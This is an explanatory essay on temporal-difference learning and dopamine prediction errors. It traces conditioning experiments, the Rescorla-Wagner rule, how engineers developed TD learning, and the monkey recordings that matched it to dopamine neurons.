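# Dopamine and temporal-difference learning: a learning rule reached by both evolution and engineers

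## Prediction errors, dopamine and the question the match raises

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a rule by which a machine learns to predict reward. The machine makes a new prediction at every moment and uses it to correct the previous one, so it can learn without waiting for the final outcome. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the rule in the 1980s. In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that neurons in the monkey midbrain that release the chemical messenger dopamine fire faster and slower much as the rule's error signal rises and falls. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count the idea that dopamine carries this error among the most influential in neuroscience. They also think the field will probably either improve the TD account a good deal or drop it.

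Evolution and engineers seem to have found the same learning rule independently, which would make it a convergent discovery. If two such different searches both reached this rule, it may be easy to find, and engineers might expect to find the brain's other learning rules too. That inference has several steps, and any of them could be wrong.

### Conditioning and blocking

In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event signals another. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov sounded a metronome shortly before giving a dog food, and after several repetitions the dog salivated at the sound alone. The metronome is the cue, the food is the reward, and salivating at the cue is the conditioned response. The outcome can also be unpleasant, as when a rat hears a tone before each shock and eventually freezes at the tone. If the experimenter scatters cues and outcomes at random, no response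 develops even if the animal hears the cue many times, according to *Learning to predict*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*.

An effect known as blocking shows that an animal can fail to connect a cue with food even when the cue repeatedly comes just before it. Psychologists had at first assumed that this closeness in time was enough. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes blocking with a light and a sound. A rat first learns that a light means food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows. When tested afterwards, the rat expects food after the light but not after the sound, although food had followed the sound every time in training.

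Leon Kamin discovered the effect in the 1960s, using shock in place of food. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) trained hungry rats to press a bar for food pellets, then measured how much a three-minute warning signal that ended in a half-second shock reduced their pressing. The score was the number of presses during the signal divided by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A score of .50 means the signal had no effect on pressing, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing during the signal.

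| Training | Score when tested with the light alone |
|---|---|
| 8 trials of light and noise together | .05 |
| 16 trials of noise, then 8 of light and noise together | .45 |
| 24 trials of noise, no light before the test | .44 |

Rats in the top two rows had the same eight pairings of light with shock, but rats that had already learned that the noise predicted shock ended up no more afraid of the light than rats that had never encountered it.

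Kamin's data went against his first guess, that the old cue held the rats' attention and made them miss the new one. On the first trial with the added light, before the shock came, the median score of 153 pretrained rats rose from .02 to .15, so they had noticed something. A more sensitive test showed that blocked rats did learn a little about the light, and Kamin traced all of this learning to that first combined trial. He then raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when he added the light, and the block almost vanished, with a score of .14. Rats that had the strong shock from the start were still blocked, with a score of .36, so the change in the shock mattered, not its strength alone.

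He concluded that an animal connects a cue with an outcome only if the outcome "surprises" it. He guessed that a surprising shock makes the animal scan back over what it has just seen and heard. Most later theory kept the idea that learning depends on surprise but left out the backward scan.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put surprise into arithmetic in 1972. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, followed its use from animal learning into research on verbal learning, social psychology and even the body's regulation of itself, and judged that few models in experimental psychology had been as influential. After each trial, the strength V of every cue present changes by

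ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

λ is the amount of learning the outcome can support, which is larger for a bigger reward and zero when there is no reward. ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present, which represents what the animal expected. α and β set the speed of learning and depend on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. The term in brackets is the prediction error. All the cues on a trial share it, so psychologists call it a "common error term". *How common is a common error term?* discusses this idea in conditioning with chains of cues.

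Blocking follows from this rule. Let λ be 1 and let α × β be one half. Over the first trials, the light's strength climbs from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and levels off near 1. Once the sound is added, the animal expects 1 + 0 and gets 1, so the error is zero and the sound gains no strength. Kamin's stronger shock raises λ, which makes the error positive again, and the sound gains strength.

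The rule also correctly predicts that cues can lose strength even when reward follows every trial. Suppose an experimenter trains the light and the sound separately until each has a strength of 1, then presents both with the usual single reward. The animal expects 2 and gets 1, so both cues should lose strength. Rescorla reported this effect in 1970.

The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had already published essentially this formula in 1960, as a way of adjusting weights to minimize the average squared error. So psychology and engineering had arrived at much the same rule once before, and that rule was simpler than TD learning.

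The Rescorla-Wagner rule has two gaps that matter here, and one is that it ignores timing within a trial. It makes a single update per trial, so it predicts the same learning whether food comes one second or ten seconds after a light. But animals learn when to expect things. A rabbit that hears a tone before a puff of air to the eye learns to close its inner eyelid early, and with practice the closure peaks just when the puff is due. Dudhabhate and Costa note that critics could see this limitation of the rule from the start.

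The other gap concerns cues that predict other cues. After the metronome had come to mean food, one of Pavlov's assistants showed the dog a black square and then sounded the metronome, with no food. Within ten such trials the dog salivated at the square, even though food had never followed it. This is second-order conditioning, and the formula predicts the opposite. With no food, λ is zero and the metronome brings an expectation of about 1, so the error is about −1 and the square should acquire a negative strength. *SSCC TD*, a paper on how to represent cues in TD models, explains that the rule cannot pass strength from one cue to an earlier one. With enough foodless pairings, however, animals do come to treat the earlier cue as a sign that food will *not* come.

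TD learning closes both gaps but leaves at least one other open. If an experimenter presents a cue many times on its own before conditioning starts, the animal is slower to learn about it afterwards. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, those early presentations should have no effect, because the animal expects nothing and gets nothing. The simplest form of TD learning has the same problem.

### Value and policy

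A learner has to predict more than the next outcome to deal with chains of events. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that addresses this problem. It studies how an agent, such as an animal, a program or a robot, can learn from reward without a teacher to show it the right action.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) uses a foraging bird as an example. At any moment the bird is in some situation, or state, such as a particular field. It can take actions, such as flying on or digging, and sometimes it finds a worm, which is its reward. The bird's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy can involve chance. For example, each day the bird might have a 90% chance of returning to yesterday's field and a 10% chance of trying a new one.

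The value of a situation is the total future reward that the agent can expect from there, with later rewards usually counted for less:

V = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The r's are the rewards now, one step from now, two steps from now and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a worm three steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, of a worm eaten now.

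A location's value depends partly on the agent's policy. Jensen shows this with a small grid in which an agent gains 50 points at a goal, loses 100 by stepping off a cliff and loses 1 for any other step. Squares beside the cliff have high value for an agent that follows the best route, but low value for one that moves at random, even when the goal is close, because it often falls.

Learned values help a forager work out which of its steps was a mistake. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may reach the dead end only many steps later, but if it has a value for each place, it can detect the mistake as soon as it moves from a better place to a worse one. The TD error measures such changes by adding the current reward to the discounted value of the next situation and subtracting the value of the present one. This also explains Pavlov's black square, which brings no food but leads to the metronome,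 which has value. When γ is zero, only immediate reward counts, and the error reduces to the one in the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

### How one signal could teach a brain

Most dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, in two neighbouring areas called the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. They send their fibres forward to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. The lower part of the striatum includes the nucleus accumbens. Researchers connected these neurons with reward well before TD learning. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effect on its targets. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathways electrically, often in preference to food. Drugs that block dopamine receptors make rats slower to learn to press a bar for a pellet.

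The fibres of dopamine neurons branch widely, so a brief burst or dip in the neurons' firing, known as phasic dopamine, affects a great many connections at roughly the same time. This signal can convey only how much better or worse than expected an outcome was, as a single number. It doesn't identify which cue or action was responsible, so it isn't obvious how it could teach very much.

The connections themselves can supply the missing part. Suppose that fibres from the cortex carry signals to the striatum about which cues are present, and that the strength of each connection stores how much reward its cue predicts. A simple local rule is then enough, in which a connection changes in proportion to the dopamine signal, but only if its incoming fibre has just been active. If a light was on and the sound was off, a burst of dopamine strengthens only the light's connection. The wiring suits this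 rule, since dopamine fibres reach the same tiny spines on striatal neurons where the cortical fibres end. According to *Learning to predict*, the real rule has at least one condition that the simplest TD model lacks, which is that the receiving neuron must also be active.

The same number could improve a policy, because an animal that repeats actions when dopamine rises and tries something else when it falls will tend to make better choices over time. Schultz and colleagues cautioned that a single number may be enough only where the choices are few, and that an animal guided by that number alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They expected other parts of the brain to identify the kind of reward.

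### The argument in four premises

The inference from dopamine to the brain's learning algorithms in general needs four premises:

1. The brain uses TD learning.
2. Engineers reached TD learning without copying the brain.
3. A solution that two separate searches reach is easy to reach.
4. What holds for TD learning holds for the brain's other learning algorithms.

Premise 1 needs support from experiments in which researchers switch dopamine neurons on or off and observe what the animal learns. The monkey recordings are not enough, because neurons could fire like an error signal without anything in the brain learning from it. Two groups of findings count against the premise. One supports a rival model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), in which animals learn by looking back from a meaningful event to its likely causes, similar to Kamin's backward scan. The other consists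 of dopamine signals that do not depend on how much reward the animal expects. Dudhabhate and Costa add that dopamine neurons differ, and that the error-like pattern is clearest in those running from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens. The brain may therefore use TD learning in one pathway but not in neighbouring ones.

Premise 2 is a historical claim. Sutton and Barto could not have copied the dopamine recordings of the 1990s, but they did know the psychology of conditioning, and Schultz and colleagues say that data on animal behaviour inspired the TD algorithm. Such data give some information about evolution's solution even without brain recordings, so the question is how much of the rule they revealed. Distributional reinforcement learning, in which the learner predicts the whole range of possible rewards and their probabilities instead of only the average, may be a cleaner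 case of independent discovery. Engineers had that method first, and neuroscientists then found signs of it in mice. Its inventors were building on TD learning, though, so they still relied indirectly on whatever TD learning had taken from animal behaviour.

The two discoveries are a small sample for judging premise 3, and a biased one, because people remember the rule that matched and forget the many engineering methods with no known counterpart in any brain. A more direct test is to have a computer program search through possible learning rules and see whether it finds this one, and how much help it needs. Prediction-error learning in insects would count as another discovery if it evolved separately from that in mammals, but not if both groups inherited it from a common ancestor.

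The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least direct evidence. Animals also learn to perceive, to adjust their movements and to find their way around places where they have never received a reward, and those abilities may not rest on rules as compact as TD learning. One of the dopamine signals that do not carry value, the action prediction error, is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly that action was expected in the situation. If the brain uses this signal to learn habits, then a second learning rule operates alongside TD learning, which raises the same question of whether engineers had already found it.

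## How engineers arrived at temporal-difference learning

The earliest known use of a temporal-difference method was in a checkers program that Arthur Samuel published in 1959. This was almost twenty years before Sutton and Barto began working together, and long before anyone had a dopamine recording to compare it with. Several other people later arrived at all or part of the idea by different routes. Whether they did so without copying the brain, as premise 2 requires, depends on what each knew about animals at the time.

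### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's program scored each board position by multiplying features of the position by adjustable weights and adding the results. It looked some moves ahead and picked the move that led to the best scores. Samuel meant the score to predict the game's outcome. Such a prediction is hard to learn because the outcome comes only at the end, and dozens of earlier moves may deserve the credit.

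Samuel's solution was to have the program learn during the game. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, describes how the program compared its scores for two successive positions and adjusted the weights to move the earlier score towards the later one. Researchers now call this bootstrapping.

Nothing in the method tied the scores to winning. If the program gave every position the same score, successive scores would agree and there would be nothing to correct, but the scores would be useless. Samuel tried to prevent this by adding a fixed term for the program's lead in pieces, though the adjustable weights could still cancel it out. He saw the program get worse during long runs of play against itself, and found that setting its largest weight back to zero made it improve again. Samuel thought the program had been stuck and the reset freed it. Sutton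 suggested that it may instead have drifted towards scores that hardly changed during a game and had little to do with who won.

Sutton wrote that Samuel's program came to rival human masters, whereas Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, says it played better than Samuel himself but worse than expert players.

Samuel seems to have taken his idea from computing. Claude Shannon had suggested in 1950 that a chess program might improve by adjusting its scoring function as it played, and Samuel did not mention animal learning. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, pointed out that Samuel's method resembled what psychologists call secondary reinforcement, in which something that has often come with food, such as the sound of a dog trainer's clicker, starts to work as a reward itself. Minsky also gave the name "credit assignment" to the problem of dividing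 the credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it.

Little came of this for more than a decade. Most researchers turned to supervised learning, in which a teacher gives the machine the right answer for each example and the machine reduces the difference between that answer and its own. In trial-and-error learning, the machine gets only a reward, which indicates how well things went but not what the right answer was. Barto thinks that many of the researchers nonetheless believed they were still studying trial and error. In 1954, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a network that learned from reward, but their next paper, a year later, was entirely about classifying patterns.

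### Pleasure-seeking neurons and a balancing pole

Harry Klopf, a senior scientist at a US Air Force laboratory, thought that machine-learning researchers were neglecting what animals do. In 1972 he proposed that every neuron is a hedonist, which treats excitatory signals from other neurons as reward and inhibitory signals as punishment, and changes its connections to get more reward. Most biologists then explained living things by homeostasis, the tendency to hold quantities such as body temperature steady. Klopf argued that homeostasis was only a means to the overriding goal of maximizing something like pleasure. His theory was further from TD learning than Samuel's method had been, but he connected trial-and-error learning in machines with a large body of experiments on animals.

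In 1977 the Air Force began funding a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to find out whether Klopf's theory had merit. Barto joined as a postdoctoral researcher, and Sutton followed soon after as a graduate student with a degree in psychology. As an undergraduate at Stanford, Sutton had searched the library for work on learning machines and found mostly pattern recognition. He knew from psychology that animals do things to get rewards, he said in *A Rewarding Line of Work*, an article in Communications of the ACM. He also found Klopf's work and wrote to him, and Klopf suggested that he apply to Amherst, according to *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the magazine's interview with Barto and Sutton. Barto recalls in the magazine's *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* that the funders asked only for reports, and that the professors in charge left the newcomers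 almost entirely alone.

They rejected parts of Klopf's theory after examining it. In 1978 Sutton developed other parts into learning rules driven by the change from one prediction to the next. He and Barto refined these rules into a model of classical conditioning, which they published in 1981. They first used TD learning to explain how animals learn, and later applied it to an engineering problem.

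That problem was balancing a pole hinged to the top of a cart. A controller has to keep the pole up by pushing the cart left and right along a short track. In 1964, Bernard Widrow and a colleague trained a controller on this task using a teacher who could already do it. Donald Michie and a colleague made the task much harder in 1968 by removing the teacher. Their controller received only a failure signal, when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of the track, and the push that caused the failure might have come many pushes earlier.

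Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson described their own controller in 1983. One part, now called the actor, chose the pushes, and another, called the critic, learned to predict failure. Suppose the pole swung from a position that had usually been safe to one that had often ended in a fall. The critic's prediction of failure rose immediately, and this increase served as a penalty for the push just made. It also corrected the critic's earlier prediction. The actor could therefore learn from a bad push without waiting for the pole to fall.

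### Learning a prediction from a prediction

Sutton studied this arrangement in his 1984 doctoral thesis. In the 1988 paper he separated the critic from the actor and treated TD learning as a general method of prediction, whether or not reward was involved. His main example was a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday, then compares each day's forecast with the weather. A TD learner raises its prediction for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast comes in.

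A learner can sometimes do better by learning from a guess about the outcome than from the outcome itself, as Sutton showed with the example of a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. One day the player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there into the bad one, and happens to win. A learner that uses only final outcomes will rate the unfamiliar position as a winning one, because it won the only game in which that position occurred. A TD learner will rate it as bad, because it led to a position known to be bad. The TD learner is probably right, since its rating draws on all the earlier games rather than one lucky result.

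Sutton also showed that the older method is a special case of the new one. Suppose the forecast chance of rain on Saturday goes from 50% to 75% to 60%, and then it rains, which counts as 100%. The changes are +25, −15 and +40, which add up to 50, the difference between the first forecast and the outcome. A learner can therefore correct its first forecast a little with each change and end up with the same total correction as if it had waited for the outcome. When predictions are weighted sums of features, this procedure, which Sutton called TD(1), makes exactly the same adjustments over the whole sequence as the Widrow-Hoff rule of 1960, the engineers' version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

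Sutton then made the corrections smaller for older predictions, multiplying them by a factor λ (lambda) for each step back in time. When λ is 1, the corrections don't shrink, and the result is TD(1). When λ is 0, each change corrects only the prediction just before it. This is TD(0), the simplest form of the rule and the one used in the examples below. Sutton proved for certain simple cases that TD(0)'s predictions settle, on average, at the correct values. He also proved that if TD(0) goes over a limited set of data repeatedly, it reaches the best estimates that the data support, whereas the Widrow-Hoff rule reaches the estimates that best fit the outcomes in that set. The two sets of estimates can differ, as they do for the player with one lucky win.

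### From Bellman's equation to the TD error

Mathematicians already had the equation behind TD learning. In the 1950s Richard Bellman, an applied mathematician, was working on problems in which someone must make a series of decisions and each one affects what is possible later. His equation follows from the definition of value, which for a situation at time t is:

V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

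E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Every term after the first contains at least one γ, so one γ can come outside a bracket:

V(t) = E[r(t) + γ(r(t+1) + γr(t+2) + …)]

The inner bracket is the total discounted reward from the next moment onwards, and the average of that is the value of the next situation. So

V(t) = E[r(t) + γV(t+1)]

Any correct set of values has to satisfy this consistency condition. Bellman's methods for solving such equations, called dynamic programming, require advance knowledge of how likely every situation is to lead to every other and how much reward to expect in each. They can also take a great deal of computing. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions in one standard description, and Barto estimated that the fastest computers of the early 1990s would have needed more than 1,000 years to go through them once.

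An animal has no table of probabilities. Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, showed how to do without one by replacing each average with a single sample. For the average reward, the learner substitutes the reward it has just received. For the average value of all the situations that might come next, it substitutes its current estimate for the one that did come next. The two sides of the condition will then usually disagree, and the difference between them is the TD error, written δ (delta):

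δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one, where the learning rate α sets how far:

new V(t) = old V(t) + α × δ(t)

One sample is often misleading. Suppose a situation leads half the time to another worth 1 and half the time to one worth 0. Its value, without discounting, is 0.5, but even a learner that has this value right will get an error of +0.5 on some visits and −0.5 on others. These errors cancel out over many visits, and a small learning rate keeps any one of them from changing the estimate much.

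The method can seem circular, because at the start the learner corrects one bad guess with another. Chris Watkins explained why the errors still shrink. Each new estimate includes a real reward, which Samuel's program did not use, and the guess in it is multiplied by a discount factor, γ. Suppose γ is 0.9 and none of the learner's values is wrong by more than 10 points. Then the estimate it moves towards is, on average, wrong by no more than 9 points in any situation. As real rewards keep entering the calculation, the errors in the guesses keep shrinking.

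### A cue, a delay and a reward

The rule is easiest to follow with a numerical example. A light comes on (state A), the animal waits for a moment (state B), and a reward of 1 arrives at the end of B. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and all values start at zero. The light comes at unpredictable times, so we treat the value of the period before it as fixed at zero.

On the first trial, the animal gets no reward in A and moves to B, which has no value yet, so the error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. At the end of B the reward arrives and the trial is over, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Half of that error is added to the value of B, which rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the move from A to B brings no reward but leads to a state now worth 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and half of it raises the value of A to 0.25.

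| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error on moving from A to B | Error at the reward | V(A) afterwards | V(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The values in B are the same as the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives for a single cue, and A lags one trial behind. The error moves from the reward, through the delay, to the light, the earliest sign that a reward is coming. The errors in each row add up to 1 for the same reason that the changes in the weather forecast added up to the error in the first forecast.

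Now suppose the animal is fully trained and the experimenter withholds the reward. The light still produces an error of +1, and the move from A to B still produces none. At the end of B the animal gets 0 when it expected 1, so the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The value of B drops to 0.5, so on the next trial the error will be negative when the animal enters B, before the reward is due.

All this depends on the state representation, the way the learner divides up its experience. In the example, one state ends exactly when the reward is due. If the learner could not tell one moment of the delay from another, it could not detect when the reward was late.

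### How Watkins joined the two lines

Bellman and Samuel both worked on these problems in the 1950s, but Barto has found no publication in which either refers to the other. This surprised him, and his best explanation is that researchers in AI and control engineering had too little contact. Dynamic programming also did not look like learning. In its usual form it starts at the end of a sequence and works backwards, while an animal has to learn as events unfold. Bootstrapping gets the same effect while the learner moves forward, by passing value back one step each time through the sequence, as in the table above.

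Watkins made the connection in the late 1980s. He had failed to complete a doctorate on how intelligence develops in children and was working for the electronics company Philips in England, as he recalls in his memoir *Reinforcement Learning*. At a workshop in California in 1987, he got bored during a talk and interrupted to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning. The speaker replied that it had all been done. Sutton liked the question and gave Watkins some papers during the coffee break, including the one on the balancing pole.

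Watkins read that paper over and over on the flight home. The algorithm seemed to him unconnected to any other theory, but he felt sure that some theory must explain why it worked. He found that theory in the company library, in a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. The book assumed that the whole problem was known in advance. Watkins asked what would happen if a small animal lived inside the problem and could discover it only one state at a time.

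Watkins's thesis, submitted in May 1989, treated reinforcement learning as dynamic programming done gradually, from experience. It also introduced Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each state. With these values, a learner can pick the best action without a separate actor or knowledge of where the action will lead. Barto, who happened to be on sabbatical at Watkins's old college in Cambridge that spring, commented on a draft and became the thesis's external examiner.

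### How independent was the discovery?

Barto told Communications of the ACM that the dopamine data did not exist at the time, and he has written that he and Sutton knew nothing then about how dopamine neurons behave. They were interested in brains, though. Klopf's theory was about neurons, one of the professors who ran the project was a neurophysiologist, and the 1983 paper described the actor and the critic as "neuronlike" elements. Barto and Sutton would presumably have used evidence about a reward signal in the brain if there had been any.

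The engineers used evidence about animal behaviour. In a conversation published by AIhub, Sutton called his background in animal learning theory the origin of his work on reinforcement learning. Barto said that the TD algorithm is based on this theory, "where predictors of reward act as reward themselves". This effect is called secondary reinforcement. The TD formula represents it with the term γV(t+1), which lets the value of the next situation stand in for a reward and distinguishes the algorithm from the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Schultz and colleagues were therefore right to write in 1997 that behavioural data had inspired the algorithm.

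Still, the data did not determine the formula. Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 rule could not produce second-order conditioning, even though Pavlov's laboratory had demonstrated it decades earlier.

Control theory could in principle have led to TD learning without psychology, since the derivation needs only Bellman's condition and the replacement of averages with samples. Watkins's work is weak evidence that this would have happened in practice, because an interest in animals led him to the algorithm and he looked for the theory afterwards. Paul Werbos, who proposed similar methods in 1977 and connected them with dynamic programming, provides somewhat stronger evidence, although his paper was about models of intelligence as well as forecasting.

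The best case is Ian Witten, who published what is now called TD(0) in 1977 as part of a controller for problems of Bellman's kind. He had first submitted the work in 1974, before the Amherst project existed. Sutton credits him as the first to propose correcting a discounted prediction in this way. Witten's work did have some connection to psychology. It grew out of STeLLA, a trial-and-error learning system that John Andreae had developed in the 1960s, and the idea of trial-and-error learning came from the study of animals. But that idea alone does not imply correcting a prediction with the next prediction. Sutton and Barto came across Witten's paper only in 1981, when they were finishing their work on the actor and critic.

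Samuel also arrived at bootstrapping with no apparent help from psychology or control theory, though he did not tie his predictions to a real outcome. In John Holland's "bucket brigade", rules in a program bid for the chance to act, and each winner's bid goes to the rule that enabled it, so credit passes back along the chain. This was probably not a separate discovery, since Sutton traced its central idea to Samuel.

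So people who were not studying animals could find the rule, but not quickly. Bellman's equation was in print by 1957, and seventeen years passed before Witten submitted his paper, even though the missing step takes only a few lines. That delay counts against the idea that TD learning was easy to find, unless the main obstacle was that so few people in control theory were thinking about learning.

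Temporal-difference learning drew on psychology, which makes its later match with dopamine less of a coincidence. A good description of how animals learn had some chance of resembling the mechanism in their brains. But many different mechanisms could produce the same conditioning, and nothing in the behaviour of Pavlov's dogs implied that a single group of neurons would broadcast the prediction error.

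## The monkey recordings and how the match was noticed

Wolfram Schultz, a neurophysiologist at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, began studying dopamine because of Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine neurons in the midbrain and makes it hard for patients to start movements. In *Responses of Midbrain Dopamine Neurons to Behavioral Trigger Stimuli in the Monkey* (Schultz, 1986), he described recordings of these neurons in healthy monkeys as they reached for food. He was not testing a theory of learning, and for several years he did not interpret his results in terms of prediction errors.

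### Apple, juice and a missing click

Romo and Schultz (1990), in *Dopamine Neurons of the Monkey Midbrain*, let monkeys reach whenever they liked into a covered box they could not see inside. Sometimes their fingers found a piece of apple stuck to the end of a wire, and sometimes only the wire. More than 80% of the dopamine neurons gave a short burst when the fingers touched apple. They did not respond to the arm movement, the empty box or the bare wire. In another version of the task, the door of the box opened as a signal to reach, and there was always apple inside. In this version, 77% of the neurons burst when the door opened and did not respond when the monkey touched the apple.

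In an experiment published in 1992, Schultz's group watched this change happen during learning. A light came on, the monkey moved its hand from a key to a lever, and half a second later it got a drop of juice. Early in training, the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkey had learned the task, they fired a burst when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice.

Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg (1993), in *Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli*, then gave two monkeys a harder problem, now with two levers. An instruction light above one lever showed which to press, and a separate trigger light showed when to move. If the monkey touched the correct lever, it received apple juice half a second later. Each day the experimenters lowered a fine electrode into the midbrain and recorded one neuron at a time, 239 in all. They recognized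 dopamine neurons by their long electrical impulses and slow firing, at most 9 impulses a second, compared with 70 to 90 in another type of neuron nearby.

The monkeys learned three versions of the task, which differed in when the trigger light came on. The table shows how many neurons burst at each event after the monkeys had learned each version.

| When the trigger light came on | Burst at instruction light | Burst at trigger light | Burst at juice |
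|---|---|---|---|
| Together with the instruction light | 26 of 55 (both lights at once) | 26 of 55 (both lights at once) | 2 of 55 |
| Exactly 1 second after it | 17 of 35 | 3 of 35 | 4 of 35 |
| 2.5 to 3.5 seconds after it, at random | 28 of 73 | 36 of 73 | 8 of 73 |

Few neurons responded to the trigger light when it came at a fixed time, but about half did when its timing varied, even though the light meant the same thing in both cases.

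While they were still learning, the monkeys sometimes pressed the wrong lever and got no juice. Schultz and his co-workers had recordings from more than ten of these errors for nine neurons that fired in bursts when juice arrived. In all nine, firing fell at the time the juice would have arrived, by 59% on average. No light or sound marked that moment, not even the click of the juice valve, and the monkey had touched the lever half a second earlier.

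It was still unclear why juice sometimes caused a burst and sometimes did not. In *Importance of unpredictability for reward responses in primate dopamine neurons*, Schultz and Mirenowicz (1994) gave two monkeys drops of liquid outside any task, with no signal beforehand, and three quarters of the neurons burst. The same neurons responded to liquid while a monkey was learning a task that began with a sound, but after learning they responded to the sound instead. They concluded that the neurons responded to the liquid because it came at a time the monkey could not predict.

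In their 1997 review, Schultz and colleagues reported that 55 to 80% of neurons showed each of these responses. But in the 1993 experiment, only 19 of 76 neurons (25%) burst at juice, even during learning. The monkeys had already earned juice from the same apparatus in tens of thousands of trials, so the juice may not have surprised them much. A smaller surprise should produce a smaller burst, which is easier to miss in a statistical test. This explanation is reasonable, but it came after the results were known, and the recordings were less uniform than the review suggests.

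### The theorists who recognized the pattern

Peter Dayan and Read Montague were postdoctoral researchers in Terrence Sejnowski's laboratory at the Salk Institute in San Diego when they saw Schultz's results, according to the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). They already knew TD learning, and by 1992 they had published an abstract with Sejnowski and Steven Quartz on how brain systems with widely branching fibres might help an animal learn what to expect.

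The recordings looked familiar to someone who knew the algorithm, because the bursts and dips matched the positive and negative TD errors before and after training. Barto told Communications of the ACM that the connection is "really obvious when you see the data". Sutton agreed that it was obvious in retrospect, but also called it a huge insight. Barto proposed a similar idea with James Houk and James Adams in 1995.

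Schultz's group had come close to the idea of a prediction error without temporal-difference theory. To explain the dips, they suggested in 1993 that dopamine neurons receive two inputs. One excites them when juice arrives, and the other inhibits them when juice is due, whether or not it comes. Together, these inputs would subtract expected reward from actual reward, which is most of a prediction error.

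Yet the same paper concluded that dopamine neurons probably do not encode the expectation of reward because, unlike some neurons in the frontal cortex and striatum, they did not keep firing while the monkey waited. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, pointed out that TD learning predicts this silence, since the TD error reflects *changes* in the prediction. When the light comes on, the prediction rises and the neurons burst. The prediction then stays level until the juice is due, so there is no error to signal. The same formula also explains the dip.

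Other scientists were slow to accept this. Montague recalled in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013) that the monkey paper was rejected seven times before it appeared in 1996. "Somehow we tripped and guessed a basically correct setting," he said.

### A separate signal for every moment

The model had to explain how a neuron could dip at the right time with nothing to prompt it. If the light had only one connection weight, the model could not represent both when the light came on and when the juice was due. Montague and colleagues therefore assumed that the light sets off a chain of signals, one for each moment after it appears. The first signal, x₁, equals 1 one step after the light and 0 at all other times. The second, x₂, equals 1 two steps after the light, and so on. Each signal has its own weight, and the prediction is the weighted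 sum:

V(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + w₃x₃(t) + …

Only one signal is on at a time, so the prediction at any moment is that signal's weight, which the TD error then adjusts. The earlier example with states A and B was a chain with two links. Sutton and Barto had used longer chains in their models of conditioning, where they called such a chain a "complete serial compound".

In one simulation, the light came on at step 41 and the reward came at step 54. Over about 60 trials, most of the error moved from the reward to the light. The program withheld the reward on every fifteenth trial, as if the monkey had pressed the wrong lever, and on those trials the error turned negative at step 54.

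The model also reproduced the puzzling responses to the trigger light. When a second cue always followed the first by 10 steps, the error at the second cue disappeared with training. When the gap varied between 9 and 11 steps, some error remained, because the first cue could not predict exactly when the second would come. The model gives a reason for this result, whereas the earlier explanation from Schultz's group, that the trigger light lost its power to alert the monkey when it came at a fixed time, only describes it.

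According to the 1997 paper, a real circuit that worked this way would need one signal for the reward just received and another for the change in the prediction from one moment to the next. It would have to add the two signals and send the result back to the areas that made the prediction, in a form that could change their connections. Dopamine neurons could plausibly do the adding, since they receive input from many brain regions, but nobody had shown that this input carried the change in a prediction. The chain of signals was even more speculative. Schultz and colleagues wrote that "virtually nothing is known" about how the brain represents a stimulus over long periods.

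They also made two new predictions about a monkey that learns that a first light leads to a second light, which leads to juice. The burst should move all the way back to the first light. If the experimenter then leaves out the second light, firing should dip at the moment when that light normally comes on. In the model, each light carries part of the prediction, so leaving out the second light removes its part.

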